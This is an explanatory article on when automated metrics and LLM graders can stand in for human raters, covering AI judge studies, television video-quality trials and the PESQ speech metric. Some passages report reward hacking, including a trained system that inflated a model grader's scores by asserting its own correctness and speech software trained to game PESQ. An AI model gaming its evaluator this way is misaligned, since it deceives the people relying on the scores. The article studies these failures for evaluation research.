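# When automated metrics can validly replace human judgment in AI evaluation

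## What it means for a metric to replace human judgment

Evaluating an AI system means judging what it produces, such as a translation, a synthetic voice or a chatbot's answer. The traditional standard is a human panel, a group of people whose average or majority judgment counts as the right answer. Panels are slow and expensive, so developers often use a metric instead. A metric is any automatic procedure that turns an output into a score meant to predict human judgment. Some metrics are short formulas, and some are neural networks trained on old ratings. Many recent ones are language models instructed to score an output or pick the better of two. These are model graders, and using them is often called LLM-as-a-judge. A metric replaces the panel when people act on its score without asking the panel, and whether they should depends on the decision they are making.

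Between 2018 and 2021, a Microsoft group that builds translation systems repeatedly had to choose between shipping a new system and keeping the one in service. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of making that choice. For human evaluation, the group had both systems translate about 500 sentences and asked bilingual annotators to rate each translation from 0 to 100. The system with the higher average won, and the group used a significance test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. For automatic evaluation, software compared each translation with a reference, meaning an undistorted original or, as here, a professional's translation. The long-standing metric BLEU counts strings of words that the output shares with the reference. A newer metric, COMET, is a neural network tuned on earlier human ratings.

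COMET agreed with the human panel on which system was better in 83.4% of 3,344 pairs, and BLEU agreed in 74.6%. Many of those pairs were near-ties in which the panel's preference may have been due to chance. On the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant human preference, agreement rose to 96.5% for COMET and 88.2% for BLEU. In the other 203 of these pairs, BLEU scored the worse system higher, by a median of 1.3 points, a difference that translation researchers commonly trusted. These figures don't determine how large a shortfall a user can tolerate. A non-inferiority test requires setting that margin in advance.

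### Three uses of a score

The shipping decision depends only on which of two averages is higher. But a developer can also use a metric to judge single outputs, for instance to block an unsafe answer or choose the best of several drafts. The developer can also train the system to score higher on the metric. These uses require different things of the metric, so evidence that it works for one does not show that it works for the others.

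Ranking happens at the system level, by comparing systems' average scores, while judging a single answer happens at the item level. Suppose system A answers 82% of questions acceptably and system B 78%. A grader that errs at random on 30% of the answers is unreliable on any one of them, but given enough answers it will still rank A first, with pass rates of about 63% for A and 61% for B. A second grader errs on only 5% of the answers, but always by passing a bad answer from B. With 1,000 answers per system, it makes 100 errors, which raise B's pass rate to 88% and wrongly place it above A, at 82%.

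*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 graders score the answers of 63 systems and compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Here too, the graders that did best on individual answers were not always the best at ranking systems. One reason to expect this is that a grader's errors can be spread unevenly across systems, though the benchmarks for individual answers and for rankings also prompted the graders somewhat differently.

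Selecting single answers fails for another reason. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels that came with the data. (Pearson correlation measures the linear relation between two sets of numbers, from -1 for a perfect negative relation, through 0 for none, to 1 for a perfect positive one.) But choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. Quality varied mostly between prompts, with some prompts drawing only weak answers, and the scores reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of its comparisons ended in ties. On a separate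 set of 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%, so part of the weakness came from how the question was asked.

Training on a score is the most demanding use of a metric, because it changes the outputs that the metric has to judge. Systems built or selected to score well can come to exploit any error in the metric that earns points. In one training experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model grader scored answers against a list of criteria. The trained system produced answers that asserted their own correctness, and these averaged 0.83. The same answers averaged 0.42 when a language model regraded them with an instruction not to give credit for such assertions alone. Because the second score also came from a language model, it doesn't show how people would have rated the answers, but the drop shows how much of the original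 score depended on crediting those assertions.

A metric can have a loophole before any system is trained against it. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model graders compared sections of academic papers written by experts with sections written by models, and preferred the models' sections in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the setup. Training against such a grader would move a system away from expert writing. Tuning the grading criteria on a set of expert-written sections reversed the preference.

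Even a grader without such errors can be bad for training. Reward models are networks that score answers during training, and researchers usually rate them by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they put in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a system more slowly than a less accurate one. Training is slow when the answers that the system is likely to give get nearly equal scores, and accuracy measures only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. Small gaps do no harm when someone is only picking the top-scored answer, as long as the order is right. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, provides similar evidence. Models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good training results, but results dropped sharply when the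 reward model came from a different model family than the system in training.

Selecting systems by a metric puts optimization pressure on that metric, even if it isn't used in training. Microsoft used BLEU to choose which in-house candidates went on to human testing. BLEU's rankings matched the human panel's for 99.4% of pairs of in-house systems that had passed this filter, but for only 90.7% of pairs that matched an in-house system with an outside competitor, which had not been selected using BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the filter had discarded systems people would have preferred. They call the evidence indirect, since nobody collected human ratings for the discarded systems, and the surviving pairs may have been easy for every metric.

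All such evidence also has a validated range, meaning the kinds of content, systems and quality levels on which someone compared the metric with human judgments. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) studied graders that compare every system with one fixed reference model. These graders ranked systems well only within particular ranges of capability, even when their overall correlation with human rankings was high. Bavaresco (2025) presents JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of human-annotated datasets, and recommends checking a model grader against human annotations for each task before deploying it.

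### Correlation and the noise ceiling

For pictures, sound and speech, the panel's judgment is usually a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of its members' votes on an item from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Engineers also use the term for scores that software produces on the same scale. To prevent confusion, the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* defines labels that show whether a score comes from people, an objective model or a network planning model.

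Researchers usually test a metric by how well its scores correlate with mean opinion scores (MOS), and the television trials of 1997 to 2003 used this test among others. Pearson correlation uses the actual scores, while rank correlation uses only their order, which suits comparing systems. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, when there are no ties.

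A correlation of 1 is out of reach, because the panel's average is itself a noisy measurement. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived the limit from little more than the assumption that the votes on an item would average out to its true quality if enough people voted. For a whole test it follows that

variance of MOS = variance of true quality + (variance of single votes ÷ votes per item).

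The reliability of the mean opinion score (MOS) is the share of its variance that comes from true quality. The noise ceiling is the correlation between the MOS and a metric that outputs the true quality of every item, and it equals the square root of the reliability.

In a test with four votes per item and a vote variance of 0.64 (the average over the 18 tests that Pieper and Voran examined), noise adds 0.64 ÷ 4 = 0.16 to the variance of the MOS values. If that variance is 0.84, true quality accounts for the remaining 0.68, and the reliability is 0.68 ÷ 0.84, or 0.81. The square root is 0.90, so even a perfect predictor would correlate only 0.90 with this panel. With sixteen votes per item, the noise falls to 0.04 and the ceiling rises to 0.97. When people disagree more, the ceiling with few votes is lower. For ratings of how safe a place looks in an image, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety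 Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives an estimated ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

Reliability is also the correlation to expect between two independent panels of the same kind. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) checked this by splitting the raters of 4,974 speech clips into two halves. The correlation predicted from one half's votes was 0.80, which matched the actual correlation between the halves. In the worked example, a second panel would correlate 0.81 with the first, so a metric that reached 0.85 would track the first panel more closely than the second panel would.

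The ceiling also helps show whether a low score comes from noisy ratings or from the metric itself. Cumlin tested a speech metric, DNSMOS Pro, on a dataset where it reached 0.87 against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, it reached 0.39 against a ceiling of 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explain some of the drop, but the metric was also weak on that kind of sound.

### Agreement beyond chance

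Many evaluations produce labels, such as safe and unsafe, instead of scores. The obvious statistic is then the percentage of items on which two raters agree, and it flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a model grader each call 95% of answers safe, and they agree on 92% of answers. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

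kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If a person flags 50 of 1,000 answers as unsafe, and the grader flags 10 of those along with 40 that the person considers safe, kappa is only about 0.16. This low value reflects the grader's failure to flag 40 of the 50 answers the person considers unsafe. A grader that called every answer safe would agree with the person 95% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two raters and missing labels.

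A metric can have poor chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with people on individual items and still rank systems almost as they do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model graders re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one user's vote. Kappa ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The two graders with the highest values, 0.27 and 0.30, still ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the votes did, a Kendall's tau of 0.89. The worst grader matched the votes on 21 pairs, little better than guessing. Some of the item-level disagreement is surely noise in the votes, since one user's choice is a far less reliable standard than a panel's average.

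Even a procedure that judges nothing can produce a good ranking. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) tests automatic relevance labels for search engines and includes a baseline that assumes documents without a human label are irrelevant. The baseline's agreement with human labels (alpha) was −0.34, worse than chance, yet its ranking of the search systems correlated 0.70 with the human-based ranking.

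### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it repeats when someone measures again, and valid if it measures what its users mean to measure. Software makes reliability easy to achieve, but a reliable grader may not be valid. One of Han and Kim's graders, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged about 500 comparisons three times each and gave the same verdict every time, yet its kappa with human votes was only 0.30.

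Testing whether a grader is valid requires changes that should affect its judgment. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made some edits that left the quality being judged intact and other, minimal edits that altered it. Graders that passed a threshold for stability scored 0.945 for holding steady under irrelevant edits but 0.319 for responding to relevant ones, so a consistency check alone would have approved them.

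An automated metric can fail because its grader is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that aimed to count false assertions by AI agents working in teams. Its grader counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable graders reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the same way, so a stronger model would not have fixed it. The miscount was more common under one of the conditions compared, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

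Reliability statistics can also mislead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which needs no correct labels, was 0.52 for both the grader's verdicts and the error-free labels, because it mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations with the grader's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only that spread moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Users would need to compare the verdicts with the correct labels, which showed that the grader credited 10.4% of the points missing from answers and overlooked 0.1% of those present. A pass mark based on its scores would therefore let through too many answers.

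## Television picture quality: the trials of 1997 to 2003

Digital television saves bandwidth by compressing the picture, but heavy compression causes blur, visible blocks and jerky motion. How much this bothers viewers depends on both the scene and the equipment, so engineers compared compression systems by showing clips to human panels. By the late 1990s, broadcasters, telephone companies and research institutes had built metrics that they hoped could replace these panels. In October 1997, engineers founded the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) in Turin to test such metrics against human panels. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) would then decide whether any was accurate enough for an international standard.

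### Peak signal-to-noise ratio

Nearly all the metrics in the trials compared the processed clip with a reference, the original clip. The simplest such comparison is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE): take the difference between each pixel in the processed clip and the same pixel in the original, square it, and average over all pixels and frames. The formula in VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) is then

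PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE),

where 255 is the largest value a pixel can have. The result is in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match.

If every pixel is off by 5, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR is 34.2 decibels. If 1% of the pixels are off by 50 and the rest are exact, the MSE and PSNR are the same, although viewers might overlook the first error and immediately notice the second. PSNR does not account for where in the picture the errors are, whether texture or motion hides them, or how far the viewer sits from the screen. It also falls when the whole picture moves sideways by one pixel, because most pixel values change even though nobody sees the difference.

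Many of the metrics were designed to model what people can see. NASA's metric, for example, split the picture into coarse and fine patterns, filtered them to imitate the eye's sensitivity, and gave less weight to errors that the surrounding picture would hide. The metric from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) measured how much edge detail, motion and color the processing had added or removed.

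### Sealed test material

VQEG collected the metrics before releasing the test clips, so that developers could not tune their metrics to the clips. *Evaluation of new methods for objective testing of video quality* (Beerends, 1998) set out the plan for the first trial. Developers had until August 7, 1998 to get their programs running at an independent laboratory, and would receive the test clips only after September 25. Independent laboratories selected the clips and chose the exact compression settings, which they kept secret until the metrics were in. Developers ran their own metrics on the clips, but the laboratories repeated the calculation for a random subset of 32, and the scores had to agree to within 0.1%.

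The plan also fixed the statistics, including the Pearson and Spearman correlations between a metric's scores and the panel's averages. Another was the share of outliers, meaning clips on which the metric's score differed from the panel's average by more than twice that average's standard error. Beerends expected that, as an important test of acceptability, VQEG would compare a metric's errors with the differences between groups of viewers.

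VQEG did not follow its plan exactly. It replaced one of the four planned statistics after closer examination showed that it would not do what the planners wanted. It also added PSNR as a baseline in September 1999, a year after the developers had submitted their metrics. Adding PSNR late did little to weaken the safeguards, because it has no settings that anyone could have tuned to the clips.

Test material can no longer be used for a blind test once it is public. VQEG released the clips and votes from its first trial for research, and *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)* warns against comparing metrics trained on them with those that developers submitted before seeing them. After a later trial, described in *High Definition Television (HDTV)*, VQEG kept one of the six datasets private.

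### Phase I: a tie with PSNR

The first trial, Phase I, combined 20 source clips with 16 video systems. The clips included football, a Formula 1 car, scrolling text and an almost motionless sailboat. The systems' bit rates ranged from 768 kilobits to 50 megabits per second, and some systems added transmission errors or repeated copying on analog tape. Eight laboratories showed the resulting videos to 297 non-expert viewers and collected 26,715 votes.

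Viewers saw the original and the processed version of each eight-second clip twice, without knowing which was which, and rated the quality of both on a scale from bad to excellent. The metrics had to predict the average difference between the two ratings, called the difference mean opinion score.

Ten developers entered metrics, and VQEG reported results for nine. The tenth metric, from a German university institute, used no reference and detected errors typical of MPEG compression. Its developers ran it on only the eight systems they considered it suitable for. VQEG left it out because letting developers choose their own conditions would have made the comparison unfair.

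Depending on the statistic, seven or eight of the nine metrics were statistically equivalent to one another and to PSNR. VQEG concluded that "no objective measurement system in the test is able to replace subjective testing," and the ITU adopted no standard. When VQEG excluded certain video systems, some metrics came close to the performance of one of the laboratories, but VQEG did not consider this sufficient.

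"Statistically equivalent" meant only that the analysis found no significant difference. VQEG had split the material into four tests, by television format and by high or low quality. The analysis compared the metrics on just four correlations each, so it could detect only large differences.

The split between high-quality and low-quality systems also weakened the trial by narrowing the range of quality in each test. VQEG had separated the systems so that viewers would not squeeze their ratings together at the top of the scale, but it later blamed the narrow ranges for the trial's failure to tell the metrics apart. A narrow range of true quality also lowers the noise ceiling. NASA reported that its metric outperformed all the others on the high-quality material, with a rank correlation of only 0.72.

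VQEG offered three possible explanations for PSNR's unexpectedly good showing:

- **Breadth of the test.** Earlier studies, in which PSNR had lost, were smaller and covered fewer kinds of distortion. Metrics tuned to those kinds had an advantage there that a broader test took away.
- **Alignment.** VQEG had lined up every processed clip with its original and corrected its brightness and color levels. This removed shifts that badly damage PSNR's accuracy.
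- **Fixed viewing conditions.** The trial used one viewing distance and one screen size. Many of the rival metrics could adjust their predictions to other conditions, which PSNR cannot do, so the trial never tested this advantage.

NASA and CPqD, a Brazilian telecommunications research center, reported that their metrics had failed on repeatedly copied analog tape, which was outside the range they had designed for. Two European telephone companies had trained their joint metric almost entirely on the 50-hertz format and were surprised by how much worse it did on the 60-hertz one. NTIA's metric worked better at the system level than at the item level, because it tracked the average quality of the systems but exaggerated the damage in several scenes with fine detail.

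### Phase II: closer to the panel

For the second trial, VQEG concentrated on digitally compressed television as broadcast to the public, and made sure that each test covered a wide range of quality. VQEG's *FR-TV Full Reference Television Phase II Subjective Test Plan* (2002) set a deadline of November 29, 2002 for metrics and a date of December 10 for releasing the clips. To save time, VQEG let each developer contribute up to about 20% of the processed video. NASA objected that contributors might know details of this video that others did not, and pointed out that the three competitors who contributed video had finished first, second and fourth.

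Six metrics completed the trial, which had two tests. One used the 525-line television format, with 66 viewers in two laboratories, and the other used the 625-line format, with 27 viewers in one laboratory. Each test had 64 combinations of clip and video system.

VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) compares each metric with an "optimal model," an imaginary metric that predicts the panel's average for every clip exactly. The optimal model still has some error when compared with the individual votes, because viewers disagree and a metric gives only one score per clip. No metric can have a smaller error. In the 525-line test, with votes on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.0192 for the optimal model and 0.0241 for the best real metric, NTIA's, a ratio of 1.26. VQEG could not have distinguished a metric from the optimal model if the ratio had been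 below about 1.07, or below 1.12 in the 625-line test, which had fewer votes. No metric in either test had a ratio that low.

The tables give the main results of the two tests. The last column of each shows how often a metric led to the wrong conclusion about a pair of clips.

**525-line test**

| Metric | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Outliers | Error relative to optimal model | Wrong decisions on pairs |
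|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 0.938 | 0.936 | 46% | 1.256 | 18.5% |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 0.934 | 52% | 1.262 | 18.9% |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 0.875 | 70% | 1.590 | 28.9% |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 0.814 | 70% | 1.680 | 31.1% |
| PSNR | 0.804 | 0.811 | 73% | 1.795 | 31.8% |
| NASA | 0.759 | 0.767 | 79% | 1.955 | 35.7% |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 0.699 | 70% | 2.218 | 40.7% |

**625-line test**

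| Metric | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Outliers | Error relative to optimal model | Wrong decisions on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPqD | 0.898 | 0.883 | 33% | 1.303 | 20.4% |
| NTIA | 0.886 | 0.879 | 31% | 1.339 | 19.9% |
| NASA | 0.884 | 0.890 | 28% | 1.345 | 20.7% |
| Yonsei University | 0.870 | 0.866 | 38% | 1.390 | 23.2% |
| British Telecom | 0.779 | 0.758 | 44% | 1.652 | 30.5% |
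| PSNR | 0.733 | 0.740 | 47% | 1.773 | 34.2% |
| Chiba University | 0.703 | 0.712 | 53% | 1.848 | 35.2% |

The optimal model sets a strict standard, but people could have met it. The averages of a second panel of 66 similar viewers would differ from the first panel's only by sampling noise, which would give a ratio of about 1 + 1/66, or 1.02. The two laboratories in the 525-line test came close to this ideal. One used university students and the other a cross-section of consumers aged 20 to 75, yet their averages correlated 0.97. A fresh panel would therefore have predicted the ratings better than any of the metrics. (Later methods express such a comparison as the number of viewers that a metric is worth.)

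Whether the metrics differed significantly depended on the statistical test. VQEG first applied a formula from Phase I that accounted for the number of viewers but not the number of clips. By that formula, correlations had to differ by 0.35 in the 525-line test and by 0.55 in the 625-line test, so NTIA's 0.938 was not significantly better than Chiba's 0.681. Comparing the metrics' errors on individual votes was far more sensitive. It put NTIA and British Telecom ahead of the rest in the 525-line test, and CPqD, NTIA, NASA and Yonsei ahead in the 625-line test. PSNR was significantly worse than the best metrics in both.

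The test plan did not include this comparison of errors, which is a weakness in a trial that relied on statistics chosen in advance. But the planned statistics ranked the metrics in almost the same order, so the comparison mainly changed how confident VQEG could be in that order.

Phase II also provided evidence on how much alignment matters. This time each metric had to align the clips itself, and British Telecom, NTIA and Yonsei each calculated PSNR using their own alignment software. In the 525-line test, the strength of PSNR's correlation with the panel's ratings, before any curve fitting, was 0.61 for British Telecom, 0.70 for NTIA and 0.79 for Yonsei. The formula was essentially the same, so the differences came from how each group prepared the clips. The ITU later standardized a procedure for calculating PSNR, according to VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I*.

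Alignment problems also affected more elaborate metrics. CPqD discovered after submission that its program estimated how far each picture had shifted but never applied the correction. Fixing the error raised the program's correlation in the 525-line test from 0.835 to 0.895. VQEG kept the original figure in the main results and printed the new one in an appendix.

British Telecom's metric, labeled D in the trial, shows the danger of relying on a single test. It tied for first place in the 525-line test with a correlation of 0.937, then fell to 0.779 in the 625-line test, where it beat only Chiba's metric and PSNR. The company had reported correlations between 0.85 and 0.95 in two years of internal tests on both formats. A narrower range of quality may explain some of the drop, since the panel's averages ran from 0 to 80 in the 525-line test but only from 3 to 55 in the 625-line test. It cannot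 explain all of it, because four of the six metrics did better in the 625-line test. VQEG found that the patterns of results differed significantly between the two tests and declined to pool them. Only NTIA's metric was in the leading group in both.

### Wrong decisions about pairs

A correlation does not tell someone choosing between two video systems how often a metric would mislead them. The ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004), also known as BT.1676, provides a way to count such mistakes. For any two clips, the panel's ratings show that the first is significantly better, significantly worse or not distinguishable from the second. The metric yields the same three verdicts once its user has set a threshold, the smallest difference in scores that counts as a difference. A conflict between the two verdicts is one of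 the following errors:

- **False tie:** the panel finds a difference and the metric does not.
- **False differentiation:** the panel finds no difference and the metric does.
- **False ranking:** the panel prefers one clip and the metric prefers the other.

The ITU considers false ties generally the least serious of these errors and false rankings the most serious. BLEU produced false rankings when it reversed significant preferences of the Microsoft annotators.

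Raising the threshold reduces false differentiations and false rankings but creates more false ties. The ITU illustrates this with an invented metric and a panel that could not separate 48% of the pairs. With a high enough threshold, every pair counts as a tie, which is correct for those 48% and wrong for the other 52%. Users can choose the threshold that gives the most correct decisions, or assign a weight to each kind of error and minimize the weighted total. For instance, a broadcaster choosing between two equally expensive encoders loses little by treating a small difference as a tie, but a false ranking would lead it to buy the worse one.

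VQEG used an earlier American version of this method in Phase II. The last column of the tables combines all three kinds of error, at the threshold that produced the fewest errors. The figures count every error equally, so they do not show how many were false rankings.

VQEG also estimated each metric's resolving power, the smallest difference between two clips' scores at which the panel's ratings can be expected to differ significantly. In the 525-line test, it was about 0.21 for NTIA's metric and 0.31 for PSNR, on a scale from 0 to 1. If NTIA's metric scored two clips 0.40 and 0.55, the difference was too small to show which one viewers would prefer.

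### Standards, and metrics without a reference

VQEG advised that some of the Phase II metrics performed well enough for international standards, though it did not describe any of them as a replacement for a panel. In 2004 the ITU standardized four metrics, from British Telecom, Yonsei and its partners, CPqD, and NTIA. They appear in *Objective perceptual video quality measurement techniques for digital cable television* (2004), known as J.144, and in a companion standard for broadcasting, *Objective perceptual video quality measurement techniques for standard definition digital broadcast television* (2004).

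In the trial, only two of the metrics standardized in J.144, NTIA's and Yonsei's, were significantly better than PSNR in both tests, although the ITU's (2004) summary of J.144 describes the standardized metrics as superior to PSNR. A metric counts as significantly better if PSNR's error divided by the metric's error exceeds VQEG's threshold. CPqD's metric as submitted fell just short in the 525-line test, with a ratio of 1.068 against a threshold of about 1.07. British Telecom's fell short in the 625-line test, with 1.073 against 1.12.

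According to the same summary, the test material contained no transmission errors, so the trial gives no evidence about how accurately the metrics rate pictures damaged in transmission. Users also need the complete original clip, which is available in a laboratory or studio but rarely where the signal arrives.

A no-reference metric, which needs only the received picture, would be far more convenient for monitoring a network, but none became a standard through these trials. VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)* records that all the no-reference metrics dropped out of the second trial. Some stayed in a trial of video for small screens and computers that ended in 2008, but the ITU decided against a standard because they performed too poorly. All the no-reference metrics also dropped out of VQEG's next television trial, which ended in 2009, and its high-definition trial, which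 ended in 2010.

Both those later trials did lead to standards for reduced-reference metrics. These compare a small set of features from the original picture with the same features in the received one, so the broadcaster has to send only a little extra data.

VQEG and the ITU also tested no-reference metrics in their joint streaming-video trial from 2017 to 2020. One of the resulting standards, P.1204.5, is for a hybrid metric, which combines the picture with data about the video stream (SIGMM Records). Work on no-reference metrics that judge the picture alone was still at the planning stage in January 2025, when an ITU study group discussed a draft *Test Plan for No Reference Video Quality Measurement Methods* (2025).

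## Telephone speech: PESQ and its use outside its purpose

Telephone engineers got a standard sooner than television engineers, whose first trial ended in 2000 without one. In February 2001 the ITU published Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), a metric that predicts the mean opinion score (MOS) of speech sent through a telephone network. Researchers later used PESQ to judge software that removes noise from recordings, and then to train that software. Some of the resulting systems got excellent PESQ scores for audio that people disliked.

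### How PESQ works

PESQ compares the received speech with a reference, the clean recording that went into the network. The calculation has six steps:

1. Level alignment: the software measures the power of both recordings and scales each to the same standard level, so that a difference in overall volume does not count.
2. Handset filtering: a filter imitates a telephone handset, which strongly weakens sound below 300 hertz and above 3,100 hertz.
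3. Time alignment: the software estimates the delay for each stretch of speech separately, because the delay can change during a call, and pairs up the matching moments.
4. Model of hearing: the software cuts both recordings into short overlapping frames, measures the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as in the human ear, and converts the energy to perceived loudness.
5. Disturbance: for each frame and band, the software subtracts one loudness from the other and ignores differences too small to hear. It also calculates a second version that gives extra weight to sounds the network added, which bother listeners more than sounds it removed.
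6. Aggregation: the software combines the disturbances over all bands and then over time, giving extra weight to the worst moments. The result is two totals, D for the plain disturbance and A for the version that penalizes added sounds.

The raw score is then

raw PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 × D − 0.0309 × A.

A perfect copy has no disturbance and scores 4.5. In 2003 the ITU added a curve that converts raw scores to the scale of listeners' ratings:

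predicted MOS = 0.999 + 4 ÷ (1 + e^(4.6607 − 1.4945 × raw PESQ)).

If D is 10 and A is 20, the raw score is 2.88 and the predicted MOS is 2.65.

The ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* covers narrow-band handset telephony and narrow-band codecs, which compress speech for transmission. It reports an average correlation of 0.935 with listeners' ratings, both over 22 experiments that the developers already knew and over eight that they had not seen. Both correlations are between averages for each network condition, after a curve was fitted to each experiment, so they are closer to system-level than to item-level results.

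The alignment steps also limit what PESQ can detect. A call that is too quiet or has a long constant delay can get a perfect score, although both callers would notice the problem.

### Several versions under one name

In 2005 the ITU added a wideband version of PESQ, which covers 50 to 7,000 hertz. More than ten years later the ITU acknowledged that its filter was wrong and that the scores were too low by about 0.8 points on average. It published the correction only as text, so users had to program it themselves. Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, found no public software that included the correction, and released their own.

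On their test audio, the correction changed scores by up to 1.30 points, with a root mean squared difference of 0.52, but correlations with listeners' ratings stayed about the same. Uncorrected wideband scores, which most researchers use, may therefore still rank systems correctly, but they poorly predict the rating a panel would give. Scores from different versions are not comparable, since raw narrow-band scores differed from uncorrected wideband scores by as much as 1.86 points on the same audio.

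### From telephone calls to noise removal

Speech enhancement software is designed to remove background noise from a recording. To test it, researchers usually mix clean speech with noise, run the software on the mixture and compare the output with the clean speech, which serves as the reference that PESQ requires. Many use a public dataset called VoiceBank-DEMAND, whose test set has 824 mostly short recordings. A public leaderboard ranked systems by their PESQ scores on this test set.

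This use is outside PESQ's validated range. PESQ was developed for telephone speech, and neural networks can produce distortions that its developers had no reason to consider. Many of the recordings are also too short. The ITU's guide to PESQ calls for at least 3.2 seconds of active speech, but about 44% of the VoiceBank-DEMAND test recordings don't meet even the roughly 3-second minimum for PESQ's successor.

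PESQ nevertheless worked fairly well on ordinary enhancement systems. Torcoli and colleagues compared wideband scores with two listening tests and found Pearson correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 in one and 0.81 to 0.85 in the other, depending on the version and on how they handled stereo. A metric may still work outside its validated range, but nobody knows how well without this kind of comparison.

In a third listening test, which included a system trained to score well on PESQ, the correlation was only 0.28. Torcoli and colleagues attribute the drop to that training, but other differences between the tests could also explain it.

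Researchers had a sensible reason for training enhancement software on PESQ. The usual training target was the squared difference between the output and the clean recording, which, like PSNR, doesn't account for how people perceive errors. But a neural network learns by making small changes that improve a score, and for some steps in PESQ, it can't calculate which small changes would help. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019) solved this in *MetricGAN* by training a second network to predict the metric's scores and using its predictions to guide the enhancement network. Other programmers rewrote PESQ with approximations that a network can learn from directly.

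*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reported that an improved method raised the PESQ score on VoiceBank-DEMAND by 0.3, to 3.15, the best result at the time. PESQ had become both the training target and the measure of success, so a higher score alone no longer showed that the speech was better.

In 2011, the ITU standardized a successor to PESQ, Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis (POLQA). POLQA also compares speech with a clean reference, but it is designed for modern networks and a wider range of frequencies. On January 5, 2024, the ITU deleted the PESQ standards as out of date and referred users to POLQA. The deletion had little effect on research. A Google Scholar search by Torcoli and colleagues returned over 4,600 results for PESQ in 2024 and just over 100 for POLQA. They attribute PESQ's popularity mainly to the abundance of public software that calculates it and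 to its robustness across different uses.

### Training on PESQ alone

*The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Hamburg, tested what happens when a system learns only from PESQ. The researchers trained the same type of neural network on VoiceBank-DEMAND with different targets. One version minimized the squared error, and another, also called the PESQetarian, maximized an approximation of PESQ. The table shows average scores on the test set. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings without a reference, and ESTOI is a metric of speech intelligibility. The word error rate shows how often a speech recognizer's transcript differed from its transcript of the clean recording.

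| Audio | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | ESTOI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ (PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian would have been the best published system if judged by PESQ, but its POLQA scores were much lower than those of the unprocessed audio. The POLQA averages cover only the 56% to 57% of recordings that met POLQA's requirements, but this is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

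The researchers then asked ten audio experts to rate ten randomly chosen test recordings longer than four seconds. For each recording, the experts heard five unlabeled versions in random order and rated each from 0 to 100. The versions were the clean speech, the noisy mixture and the outputs of three systems. Of the three systems, the one trained on squared error did best. The PESQetarian came last and scored below the noisy mixture, probably because it added high-pitched sounds. The test was small, but the added sounds were obvious even in a quick check by the researchers.

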